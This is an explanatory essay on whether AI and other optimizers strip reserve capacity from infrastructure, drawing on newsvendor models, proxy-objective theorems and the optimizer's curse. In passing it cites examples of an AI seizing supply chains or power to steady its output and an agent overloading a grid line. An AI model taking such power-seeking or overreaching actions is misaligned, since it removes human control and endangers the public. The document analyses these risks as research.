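# Whether lost slack in infrastructure comes from optimization itself or from the objectives firms choose

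## Slack, tight coupling and the two explanations for lost slack

Slack is the capacity, stock, staff, time or cash that an organization holds beyond what normal operation needs. A power company has slack if it owns generators that run only on the coldest evenings of the year, and a hospital has slack if some of its beds are empty in an ordinary week. Many infrastructure and supply systems run with very little slack, which saves money on most days but makes the rare bad day much worse.

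Companies are handing more of their planning and dispatch (the ongoing choice of which generators, trucks or crews to use) to AI systems, and researchers disagree about how this will affect the remaining reserves. One explanation is that strong optimization removes slack whatever goal the owners set. If so, changing the goal will not restore the reserves, and owners would need hard limits or weaker planners. The other explanation is that optimization removes only the slack that the goal leaves out. In that case, owners can keep the powerful planner and change the goal to include slack.

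### The terms and where they come from

A buffer is slack held to absorb a particular kind of disturbance. A water company's two-week supply of chlorine, for example, protects it against late deliveries but not against a power cut.

Tight coupling is a connection between parts that leaves little time or room to stop a failure in one from reaching the next. On a power grid, a line that trips pushes its load onto neighbouring lines almost at once, and they may trip too. Buffers loosen such connections. The physicist Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, a review of how economies become unstable, describes a small model of delays, such as late trains, that shows how:

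$$\tau_i(n+1) = \left[\max_{j} \tau_j(n) - B\right]^+ + \epsilon_i$$

The delay of train *i* at the next step is the worst delay among the trains it waits for minus the spare time *B* in the timetable (or zero if that is negative), plus any new delay *ε* of its own. Delays die out if *B* is above a critical value and accumulate without limit if it is below. Close to the critical value, the network produces cascades of every size. An operator who cuts *B* by a minute may therefore see no harm for years and then see a lot of harm.

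An optimizer is any person, firm, program or AI system that searches for the option that most raises or lowers some quantity, called its objective, such as the fuel cost of meeting tomorrow's electricity demand. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, however much it worsens the objective. For example, a grid operator may require enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of its largest generator. If reserve is only one term in the objective, an optimizer will give it up when the gain in other terms is large enough, but it cannot give up reserve that a constraint requires.

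Tail risk is the chance of rare, very large losses. A reservoir that runs dry once in a century barely changes a water company's average annual results, but it could ruin the city the company serves. Winter Storm Uri, which cut power to millions of Texans in February 2021, caused a loss of this kind. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. When a substation fails, a restaurant that has to throw out its food bears a cost that the network company may never have to pay.

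The study of slack in firms goes back to Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated the firm as a coalition of groups with different interests, and defined organizational slack as the gap between the firm's resources and the payments it must make to hold the coalition together (quoted in Suzuki). Standard economic theory put that gap at zero in equilibrium, but Cyert and March thought it helped firms stay stable and adapt. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes the same slack as partly hidden reserves that let people inside the firm escape management's constraints. Slack therefore includes both padded budgets and spare pumps, and a manager trying to cut the padding may not know which slack is padding.

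*Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* gives a related definition of slack as the excess of resources over the minimum needed for the assigned tasks. Whether a reserve counts as slack then depends largely on what those tasks are. If they include surviving a once-in-fifty-years freeze, the winter reserve is not excess.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of tight coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident combined four failures that the operators could have handled individually. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, contrasts a university, which can find a substitute for an absent teacher, with tightly coupled systems such as dams and power grids. Loosely coupled systems often have substitutes and reserves by luck, but tightly coupled systems have buffers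 only if someone designs them in and keeps paying for them.

### Two explanations for the thinning

According to the optimization explanation, optimizers tend to remove slack because normal operation can do without it, so it is usually what they can give up for a gain with the least loss. A weak planner leaves reserves in place because it misses this trade, which a stronger planner finds. Adding resilience to the objective helps only with the hazards that somebody thought to include, and the resulting plan fits those hazards closely and leaves less room for any others.

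The best-known model of this argument comes from Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. A forester plants trees on a grid to maximize the harvest left after a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. Gaps between the trees act as firebreaks. The optimized forest has a high yield, with many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare, so a spark in an unlikely place burns a very large patch. One missing piece of firebreak, or a change in where sparks fall, also does far more damage than it would in a random forest. Carlson and Doyle saw the same pattern in the electric power network, which withstands most disturbances but occasionally suffers billions of dollars in losses from a small one. Optimization in this model keeps some slack but concentrates it where hazards are expected.

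Bouchaud makes the broader claim that optimization in a complex system "tends to consume the very redundancy that would protect it". Others extend the point to computing and AI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Vardi (2020) argued in *Efficiency vs. Resilience* that computer science had taught generations of students to judge algorithms by efficiency alone. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that speed, coupling and optimization removed stabilizing frictions in the 2010 Flash Crash, when high-speed trading programs briefly drained a market of buyers and sellers, and in the supply chains that struggled during the pandemic. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because in each of them the optimizers were strong and their objectives also left out the stability of the whole system, so either could have caused the damage.

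According to the objective explanation, an optimizer gives up slack when its objective assigns no value to it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this for attributes that an objective leaves out. If the objective assigns slack its proper value, a stronger optimizer will protect it better, because it will find cheaper ways to hold the same reserve.

The most direct support comes from the forest model itself. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, kept the optimizer and changed what it maximized. Where Carlson and Doyle's forester counts only the average harvest, theirs scores a fire that burns a share *s* of the forest by

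$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

With α = 1, this is the plain harvest. As α falls, large losses weigh more heavily, and when α is below zero a total loss is infinitely bad. The optimizer then makes the largest patches much smaller, and disastrous fires become rare. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 at α = −3 and to 0.888 at α = −5, a drop of less than 2%. The calculation holds the total cost of firebreaks fixed, so the new objective changes only where the slack is.

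That result undermines the claim that optimization removes protection whatever the objective. It does not refute the harder part of the claim, because the forester still knows where sparks are likely to fall. Newman and colleagues conjectured that their forests would also cope better with design errors and changed spark patterns, and they warned that caution could sacrifice more in other models.

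Engineers have made a similar argument about coupling. Perrow thought that some processes need tight coupling to run most economically. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) replied in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, and that how much risk to accept for efficiency is a choice. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. Air traffic control has kept this slack because its purpose is safety.

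### Why a firm may decline to pay for slack

Most firms exist for reasons other than providing slack. On an intermediate view, people can write objectives that value slack, but firms have little reason to choose them. This incentive view doesn't depend on any special property of optimizers, only on a decision-maker who pays for the buffer and does not bear most of the loss.

Suppose a buffer costs a firm 1 a year and prevents an outage that would otherwise have a 2% chance each year. The outage would cost the firm 10 and its customers 100.

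| Who counts the loss | Loss if the outage happens | Expected yearly saving | Cost of the buffer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Firm and customers together | 110 | 2.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The firm makes no mistake in declining the buffer. Its planner may have the right probability, the right costs and a flawless search. The buffer would pay for itself only if the firm's own loss reached 50. The loss of 100 that falls on customers is an externality, and improving the planner will not make the firm bear it.

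Perrow's account of accidents includes much of this. He blamed preventable failures partly on production pressure from competition and deregulation, and partly on what he called the socialization of risk. One large reinsurer, he wrote, found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property well, so it cut its property inspectors and insured riskier buildings to bring in more premiums. The currency gains covered the extra claims, but the public had more fires and explosions. One of his remedies was to make the organizations that run risky systems pay the costs of their accidents.

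Bouchaud partly supports the objectives explanation too, although his sentence about redundancy is a strong statement of the optimization explanation. In a supply-chain model he built with three colleagues, firms hold precautionary stocks, and below a critical level of stock, shortages cascade through the whole economy. Stocks cost money, so competition pushes firms toward that level. Crises are still very rare just above it, which tempts firms to cut stocks further. He adds that enough diversity of suppliers can remove the fragile region, and he wants objectives to include an explicit measure of robustness. That advice would make little sense if optimization consumed slack under every objective. He also says that these are toy models, with no decisive evidence behind them yet.

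### Three questions that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when one thing changes and the rest stays put:

1. If the optimizer improves and the objective stays fixed, does slack fall?
2. If the objective changes and the optimizer stays fixed, does slack return?
3. Who gains from choosing the objective that would bring it back?

Finding that better optimizers reduce slack would not by itself decide between the two explanations. Both predict a fall when the objective ignores slack, as in the firm's own accounts above, where a better planner finds the unprofitable buffer sooner. Their predictions differ when the objective already counts the customers' losses. The optimization explanation predicts that protection will still erode, through hazards left out of the objective, while the objective explanation predicts that the buffer will stay.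 A fall in slack can also be harmless, since a company that forecasts demand more accurately needs less spare stock for the same risk of running out. The relevant measure is protection against disturbances, and the size of the reserve is only a rough guide to it.

Changing the objective is the cleaner test. If the planner in the example counts the full loss of 110, it keeps the buffer, even though its abilities are the same. But it has to know that the chance of an outage is 2% a year. The chance of seeing no outage in ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. A planner that learns only from a ten-year record would therefore usually conclude that the outage never happens and drop the buffer, even while faithfully pursuing society's objective. This is the most persuasive case for the optimization explanation, and an answer to it has to come from outside the firm's own records.

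Under the complete objective, the firm's owners would lose 0.8 a year and its customers would gain 2.0. The incentive view therefore predicts that the firm will not adopt the complete objective unless the customers, a regulator or an insurer can give the owners a reason to.

### AI systems and the pressure to hand decisions over

In 2026, AI is used in infrastructure mostly for forecasting, monitoring and advice, with some direct control. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) lists possible uses in the electricity grid, including demand, supply and price forecasting, fault detection, maintenance and resource allocation. An expert quoted in *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes the use of AI throughout the oil and gas chain, from exploration through transport and refining to leak detection. *How Could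 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that systems such as production, transport and supply chains already rely on extensive automation, and argues that more automation need not reduce stability if operators keep redundancy and fallbacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, treats whether AI dampens or spreads failures as an open research question.

Tapia and colleagues tested one version of that question in a simulated grid. Their AI-equipped operators could consider every possible output or load, while the others could consider only small steps from their current position. With a few AI-equipped operators, the grid settled near its best total welfare. With many, more of the runs fell into a much worse state, because an occasional bad choice could now be a very large step. The operators confined to small steps had acted as a buffer. The result is only a reason to look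 further, because it comes from a single model whose original findings the team could not fully reproduce.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why firms might hand over such decisions anyway. The paper describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. So far, they write, people have delegated only a small share of economic choices, such as some in logistics, to automated systems. As AI becomes better and faster at investing, planning supply chains and allocating resources, they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, and perhaps become unable to compete. In line with the incentive view, they also expect that where the economy already rewards harmful behavior, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively because it is a stronger optimizer.

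This is a forecast from economic reasoning, without data on firms that kept oversight and lost. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. But one part of the argument applies to slack even without much further progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills once a task looks likely to be automated, before the automation is complete. A control-room operator who can run the system by hand when the software fails is a reserve, like a spare generator, and by their reasoning firms would stop training her replacement before the software could fully take over her job.

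## What an optimizer does with slack its objective does not value

A firm must pay for a spare operator or generator before it knows whether it will need one. Operations researchers study such choices with the newsvendor model, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before learning how many customers will come. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, so one can vary the objective and the quality of the planning separately and see how each affects the amount of spare capacity.

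### How the newsvendor model sets a buffer

The seller orders *Q* units and then faces a random demand *D*. Each unit left over costs $c_o$ and each unit short costs $c_u$, so the expected cost is

$$G(Q) = c_o\,E[\max(0,\,Q-D)] + c_u\,E[\max(0,\,D-Q)]$$

Burnetas, in *Single Period Procurement Under Uncertainty*, finds the cheapest order by setting the derivative of this cost to zero. The same answer comes from thinking about one extra unit. Let *F(Q)* be the probability that demand is no higher than *Q*. The extra unit goes unsold with probability *F(Q)*, which costs $c_o$, and meets a customer's demand with probability 1 − *F(Q)*, which saves $c_u$. Ordering more pays until the two balance:

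$$c_o F(Q^*) = c_u\,(1 - F(Q^*)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(Q^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

The best stock is therefore the level that demand stays within with probability $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$, which is called the critical ratio. If demand follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rule becomes, as Gershwin (2016), in *Inventory*, shows,

$$Q^* = \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}\right)$$

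where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The second term is the buffer.

If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a shortage costs the same as a surplus, the ratio is one half and the best stock is 100, which leaves no buffer. If a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus, the ratio is 0.95 and the best stock is about 133. The two cases use the same forecast and search, and differ only in their objective.

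The size of the buffer therefore depends on which losses the shortage cost includes. In the simplest case, Burnetas equates this cost with the seller's missed profit. He adds that the seller should raise it to cover lost goodwill if disappointed customers may stay away in future. Both are losses to the seller. Suppose a drug wholesaler loses 1 for each unit left over and 1 for each unit short, while the hospitals it supplies lose a further 18 for each unit short. The best stock is 100 units if the wholesaler counts only its own losses and 133 if it also counts the hospitals'.

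The wholesaler's objective counts shortages, but it gives them too little weight to justify a buffer. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point with an AI agent that runs a restaurant. The agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and the agent measures both accurately. Under some weightings, its best plan is still to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

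### What a better forecast takes away

If the shortage cost stays at 19 and a better forecast cuts the standard deviation from 20 to 10, the best stock falls from 133 to about 116.

| Shortage cost (surplus = 1) | Forecast error | Best stock | Chance of running out in normal operation | Chance of covering 30 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 50% | 7% |
| 19 | 20 | 133 | 5% | 56% |
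| 19 | 10 | 116 | 5% | 9% |

By the firm's own measures, the better forecast is a clear success. Rossi, in *The Newsvendor problem*, derives a formula for the expected cost under normal demand. At the best stock, it reduces to

$$G(Q^*) = (c_o + c_u)\,\sigma\,\varphi(z^*)$$

where *z\** is the buffer in standard deviations and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. The cost is proportional to the forecast error, so halving the error cuts the cost from about 41 to about 21. The firm runs out no more often than before.

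The last column of the table shows what the firm has lost. Suppose a flood, which the forecasting model doesn't account for, closes a neighboring warehouse and customers suddenly need 30 extra units. If demand is otherwise average, they need 130 units in total. The old stock would have covered that, but the new stock is about 14 units short. Allowing for the usual variation in demand, the chance of meeting the whole need falls from 56% with the old stock to 9% with the new.

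The firm held the 33 extra units because its forecasts were poor, and those units happened to be just as useful in a flood. Once the forecasts improved, the firm had no recorded reason to keep half of them. A manager comparing the two years would see lower costs and the same service, but the accounts would not show that the firm had become more fragile.

Gershwin argues from an extreme example that variability causes inventory. Water flows into and out of a tank at a steady 75 gallons a second, so a tank that starts empty stays empty. He then adds a valve on each side that opens and closes at random and passes 100 gallons a second three-quarters of the time. The average flow is the same, but the tank now sometimes holds water. He also notes that storage makes the parts of a system less dependent on each other. The newsvendor's objective has no term for that benefit, so a planner who removes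 the variability will also remove the inventory that provides it.

Adding floods to the forecast would restore little of the lost buffer. Suppose the forecast includes a 2% chance in each period that customers will need the 30 extra units. With the smaller forecast error, the best stock rises only from 116 to about 118, because the rule already allows stock to run out 5% of the time and most of the flood risk falls within that allowance. To justify a stock of 130, each unit short during a flood would have to cost about 96 times as much as a unit left over, instead of 19. If hospitals do lose that much in a flood, both the objective and the forecast were wrong; otherwise, the old buffer was larger than necessary and the firm was right to cut it.

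Gershwin points out that better forecasting raises the best stock level when the critical ratio is below one half. With a ratio of 0.25, halving the error from 20 to 10 raises the best stock from about 87 to about 93. But a firm with a ratio this low already stocks less than average demand, so it has no buffer to lose. Where a firm holds a buffer purely against forecast error, the buffer shrinks in proportion to the error.

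### A general model of what objectives leave out

The newsvendor manages a single product, but Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models an owner who may care about any number of things. It describes the world by *L* attributes, and the owner's utility *U* rises with each of them. For a power company, the attributes might be electricity sold, reliability in a cold winter and the health of its equipment.

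The attributes compete for the same resources, so in the model they must satisfy *C(s)* ≤ 0, where *s* is the list of all the attributes and *C* rises whenever any of them does. Each attribute also cannot fall below a minimum, $b_i$. The owner gives the optimizer a proxy objective that counts some of the attributes but not all.

Theorem 1 says that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy objective is at its floor. The proof is short. Suppose the final state *s\** left some unmentioned attribute *k* above its floor. The optimizer could lower *k* by a small amount ε and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute *j* by a small amount δ:

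$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon\,\mathbf{e}_k + \delta\,\mathbf{e}_j$$

Here **e** marks which attribute changes. The new state is feasible and scores higher on the proxy objective, so *s\** was not the final state.

This is the simplest form of the objective explanation. The optimizer cuts reserves to the floor because the resources above it can go toward something the objective values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell comment that the result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". If the floor is high enough, or the owner cares very little about the attribute, the floor may be the right level.

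Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the result is certain to be bad. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a compact set, which here means that the set is bounded. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. Under these conditions, completely optimizing any incomplete proxy brings the owner's utility below any chosen level, whichever search method the optimizer uses.

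Roughly, the compactness condition holds if each attribute brings the owner less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows. Reserves often meet this condition, because the first day's supply of water-treatment chemicals matters far more than the sixtieth. The condition about floors is harder to meet, because a warehouse cannot hold less than nothing, so the harm from emptying it has a limit. The practical question for physical buffers is how much harm running out would do, and for a city's water treatment it could do a great deal.

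### An example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100$$

Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Suppose the system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being and moves resources steadily toward the two attributes that count. The formulas then give these values:

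| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of this process helps the designer. The system began with more diversity and well-being than was optimal, so trading some away raised total utility to its maximum. The second half more than reverses that gain. The proxy objective rises throughout, so the designer can't use it to tell when to stop. In the paper's calculations, total utility rises and then falls, ending below its starting level for every possible pair of proxy attributes.

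The example fits the model only if the floors are at zero, because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is zero or more. It can therefore show an optimizer going too far, but not causing unlimited harm.

A company cutting its reserves could follow the same path. The early cuts may remove real waste, and their success would encourage managers to continue. If the accounts leave out what the reserves protect, the later cuts will look as good as the early ones.

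### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof of Theorem 1 requires that resources can move from any attribute to any other. This is a strong assumption for physical resources, but a firm can move money between them. For example, it can stop paying a control-room operator and spend her salary on fuel. The assumption is therefore fairly realistic for any reserve that a firm can sell or stop paying for, and much less so for one it has already built and cannot sell.

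The theorems also assume that the optimizer runs to completion. A planner that stopped partway through the example would have left the designer better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar in a different model. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. With less information, some proxies still improve on the present state if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This supports part of the optimization explanation, because a stronger optimizer can do more damage with the same flawed objective. It also suggests that deliberately using a weaker planner could work, but the owner would have to know how weak to make it.

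Some proxies remain useful even under heavy optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between a goal and the measure that stands in for it, meaning how often that gap is very large. When very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can damage the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same setup and also defines a case in which the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. Infrastructure probably belongs with the dangerous cases, because the losses that a yearly cost figure leaves out are mostly rare and very large. This is an inference from abstract results, and nobody has measured the gap for a real power company.

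Finally, the theorems assume that the owner never steps in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the owner, however strong the optimizer is. This restriction is hard to write down because the list of unmentioned attributes is long and partly unknown.

They also consider an owner who keeps revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. This reliably helps if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the owner reacts. The remedy is hard to apply to reserves against rare events. A utility may not learn how much winter fuel it needed until a severe winter arrives, and by then a fast planner could have been running down the stock for years.

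### When unvalued slack survives

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the same pattern in words years before these theorems, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), an essay for the online magazine Edge. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Russell added that better maximization and a more accurate model of the world do not help if the objective is wrong. The newsvendor's improved forecast is a small example. He admitted that researchers did not yet know how much the danger from small errors in the objective grows as decision-making improves.

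The word "often" in his remark matters, because the extreme value need not be zero. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that must keep the production of widgets, *v*, at 15. An ordinary target like that seems to give it no reason to do anything drastic. But if the AI's score is −(*v* − 15)², its expected score is

$$-\operatorname{var}(v) - (E[v] - 15)^2$$

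so it gains by making production steadier as well as by getting the average right. It might therefore build excess capacity or take control of its supply chains. The post's main worry is an AI that seizes power to keep its numbers steady. For slack, the example shows that an objective can produce spare capacity without ever mentioning it. The newsvendor's objective does the same when shortages are expensive.

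Slack that the objective doesn't value, directly or indirectly, can also survive if removing it gains nothing. In the proof of Theorem 1, lowering an attribute always frees resources for something the objective values. When it frees none, optimizing the objective doesn't require lowering the attribute. A dam built with thicker walls than it needs will keep them, because nobody can sell the extra concrete. An old pump may sit in a basement for decades because removing it would cost more than it would fetch as scrap.

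Some slack remains because equipment and goods come in whole units. In one of Burnetas's examples, demand is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, and the critical ratio is 0.75. No whole number of units covers demand exactly 75% of the time, so the best order rounds up to 3, which covers it 80% of the time. Similarly, a substation that needs one and a half transformers will have two.

Slack survives this way only as long as it has no profitable use. A planner that counts only revenue will sell the pump if scrap prices rise, and will sell the unused half of the second transformer's capacity if a neighboring factory offers to buy it.

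## Whether any written objective can protect all the slack that matters

The best case against optimization starts from a water or power company whose owners want to keep its reserves and will pay for them. They still have to tell the planner which reserves to keep, and they may forget to include some in the objective.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists know this difficulty from contracts between people. A complete contingent contract would align an agent's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims by setting a reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why such contracts are routinely impossible. People cannot think of every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Even a simple promise to deliver peas next Tuesday leaves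 out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives designers give to AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Slack is especially likely to fall into such a gap because some of it is useful in events nobody anticipated. Imagine a water company with an old depot across town. Its planner's objective includes the value of chlorine stocks, pumps and repair crews, but nobody can name a hazard that the depot protects against, so the planner sells it. Two years later a flood closes the main bridge, and the company discovers that its crews needed the depot to reach half the city. The owners could not have included the depot's value in the objective because they did not know about it.

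A company's owners could require general-purpose reserves without listing any hazards, for example by asking for 15% spare capacity of every kind. Spare cash and staff who can do several jobs help in many emergencies that nobody predicted. But the company's planner will meet this requirement with the cheapest capacity that counts. A power company might end up with spare generators that all depend on one gas pipeline. Its owners would then have to add a condition about fuel, and later perhaps another about cooling water.

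People often fill gaps in written objectives without being told to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for moving boxes with a person hired on the same terms. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the person walks around it because of law, custom and the fear of a bad reputation, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. An experienced dispatcher may likewise keep a reserve that her targets don't mention, because she would be ashamed if the hospital lost power. If a program replaces her, the reserve may disappear. This supports the optimization explanation, since the optimizer has changed and the written targets haven't. A defender of the objective explanation can reply that the dispatcher was never pursuing only the written targets, so replacing her changed the objective too.

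Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms. Their paper predates today's large language models, which can infer many unstated wishes, so the vase example fits a numerical dispatch program better than a planner built on such a model. Norms also depend on context, and nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed.

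A simpler approach is to give the planner very few actions. A program that can only set the output of generators cannot sell a depot, much as the optimizer in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* has to leave alone the attributes its objective doesn't mention. The owners lose any savings that a planner with wider control could have found. They also have to check which reserves the program can still affect, because setting generator output can run down the water behind a hydroelectric dam. A short list of actions doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent on a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out, not knowing that the line needs maintenance.

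Owners can also revise the objective as harm appears. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people often sign incomplete contracts on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Revision works well for frequent, small harms. If a planner leaves repair crews understaffed, a few repairs will be slow, and the owners can respond within weeks. With rare events, as with the utility's winter fuel, owners learn too late, and the water company might then need years to buy and equip another depot. Owners can learn some of these lessons with less harm from drills and near misses, but only about emergencies that someone thinks to rehearse.

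### The optimizer's curse

Even if the owners' objective included every possible outage at its full cost to everyone, the planner would still have to estimate how much each plan would lose to outages, and those estimates would contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who always picks the option with the best estimate will, on average, get a worse result than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased.

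A small example shows how this can remove a reserve. A power company has a plan with a full winter reserve, which it understands well and which costs $100 million a year, including expected outage losses. It also considers leaner plans that cost $90 million a year to run. Each of these would actually lose $15 million a year to outages, for a true cost of $105 million, so the company should reject them. But the company doesn't know the lean plans' outage losses and has to estimate them. Each estimate is right on average, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $5 million. The company chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total cost.

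| Lean plans searched | Lowest estimated outage loss, on average (true loss: 15) | Chance that a lean plan replaces the full reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 29% |
| 3 | 10.8 | 40% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 82% |
| 30 | 4.8 | 99% |

A lean plan looks cheaper than the reserve if its estimated loss is below 10, which requires underestimating the loss by more than one standard deviation. With one plan, the chance is 16%. A planner that searches thirty plans has thirty chances to make such an error, and it will adopt the one whose loss it underestimates most.

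The middle column uses figures from Smith and Winkler, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). They found an average bias of 0.56 standard deviations when choosing between two equally good options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.04 for thirty.

Ben-Haim also gives a short general proof. Turned around to deal with losses, it uses *r* for a plan's true loss, $\tilde r$ for the estimate, *i\** for the plan with the lowest estimate and *i′* for the plan with the lowest true loss:

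$$\tilde r_{i^*} - r_{i^*} \;\le\; \tilde r_{i'} - r_{i^*} \;\le\; \tilde r_{i'} - r_{i'}$$

The left inequality holds because *i\** has the lowest estimate, and the right one because *i′* has the lowest true loss. The estimates are unbiased, so the last expression averages zero. This means the chosen plan's estimate is, on average, too low or at best correct.

This result supports the optimization explanation more clearly than anything in the newsvendor model. The objective counts outages in full and the estimates are as good as before, yet improving the search alone cuts the reserve's chance of surviving from 84% to 1%.

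Defenders of the objective explanation can reply that a better planner would also estimate risks better. Halving the errors in those estimates helps, but a planner choosing among thirty plans would still pick a lean one about half the time. More computing power lets a company search thousands of plans, while evidence about rare outages accumulates only as they happen. The search could therefore easily improve faster than the estimates.

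The bias is smaller if some plans are truly much better than others, though it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they first put the bias at 0.22 standard deviations, then raised it to 0.54 in a 2007 correction. Shared errors also reduce the bias. If all the lean plans depend on the same storm forecast, the planner will tend to overestimate or underestimate their losses together, so searching more of them adds little bias. In the extreme case, the reserve's chance of losing stays at 16% however many lean plans the company considers, but the company is then relying heavily on a single forecast.

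Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with what they call "disciplined skepticism", by moving it toward a prior, meaning what one would have expected before the analysis. With normal errors, the adjusted estimate is

$$\text{adjusted} = w \times \text{estimate} + (1-w) \times \text{prior mean}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the typical error and τ is how much plans typically differ in their true losses. Suppose experience suggests that lean plans lose 15 on average, and that both σ and τ are 5. Then *w* is one half, and an estimated loss of 5 becomes 10. A lean plan now replaces the reserve only if its estimate is below 5, instead of below 10. If the prior is accurate, the chosen plan no longer disappoints on average.

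Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. A company that runs many similar experiments can answer this more easily, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies a related method in that setting. A grid operator has few large blackouts to learn from. If it sets the prior mean at 5 after twenty mild winters, even an accurate estimate of 15 will shrink to 10, and the adjustment will favor the lean plans. Even a good prior will sometimes lead the operator to turn down a lean plan that was safe.

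Ben-Haim offers an alternative that needs no prior. The owner sets the highest total cost she can accept, and then chooses the plan that would stay within it under the largest error:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{acceptable cost} - \text{estimated cost}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Suppose the full reserve has an estimated cost of 100 and an uncertainty of 1, and a lean plan has an estimated cost of 95 and an uncertainty of 5. Each plan's score is the owner's cost limit minus the estimated cost, divided by the uncertainty. If her limit is 105, the reserve scores 5 and the lean plan 2, so she keeps the reserve even though its estimated cost is 5 higher. If her limit is 96, the reserve's estimated cost exceeds it, so she chooses the lean plan, which scores only 0.2. An ambitious cost target can therefore remove the reserve even when the method for choosing plans is cautious.

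### A fixed objective and a very capable planner

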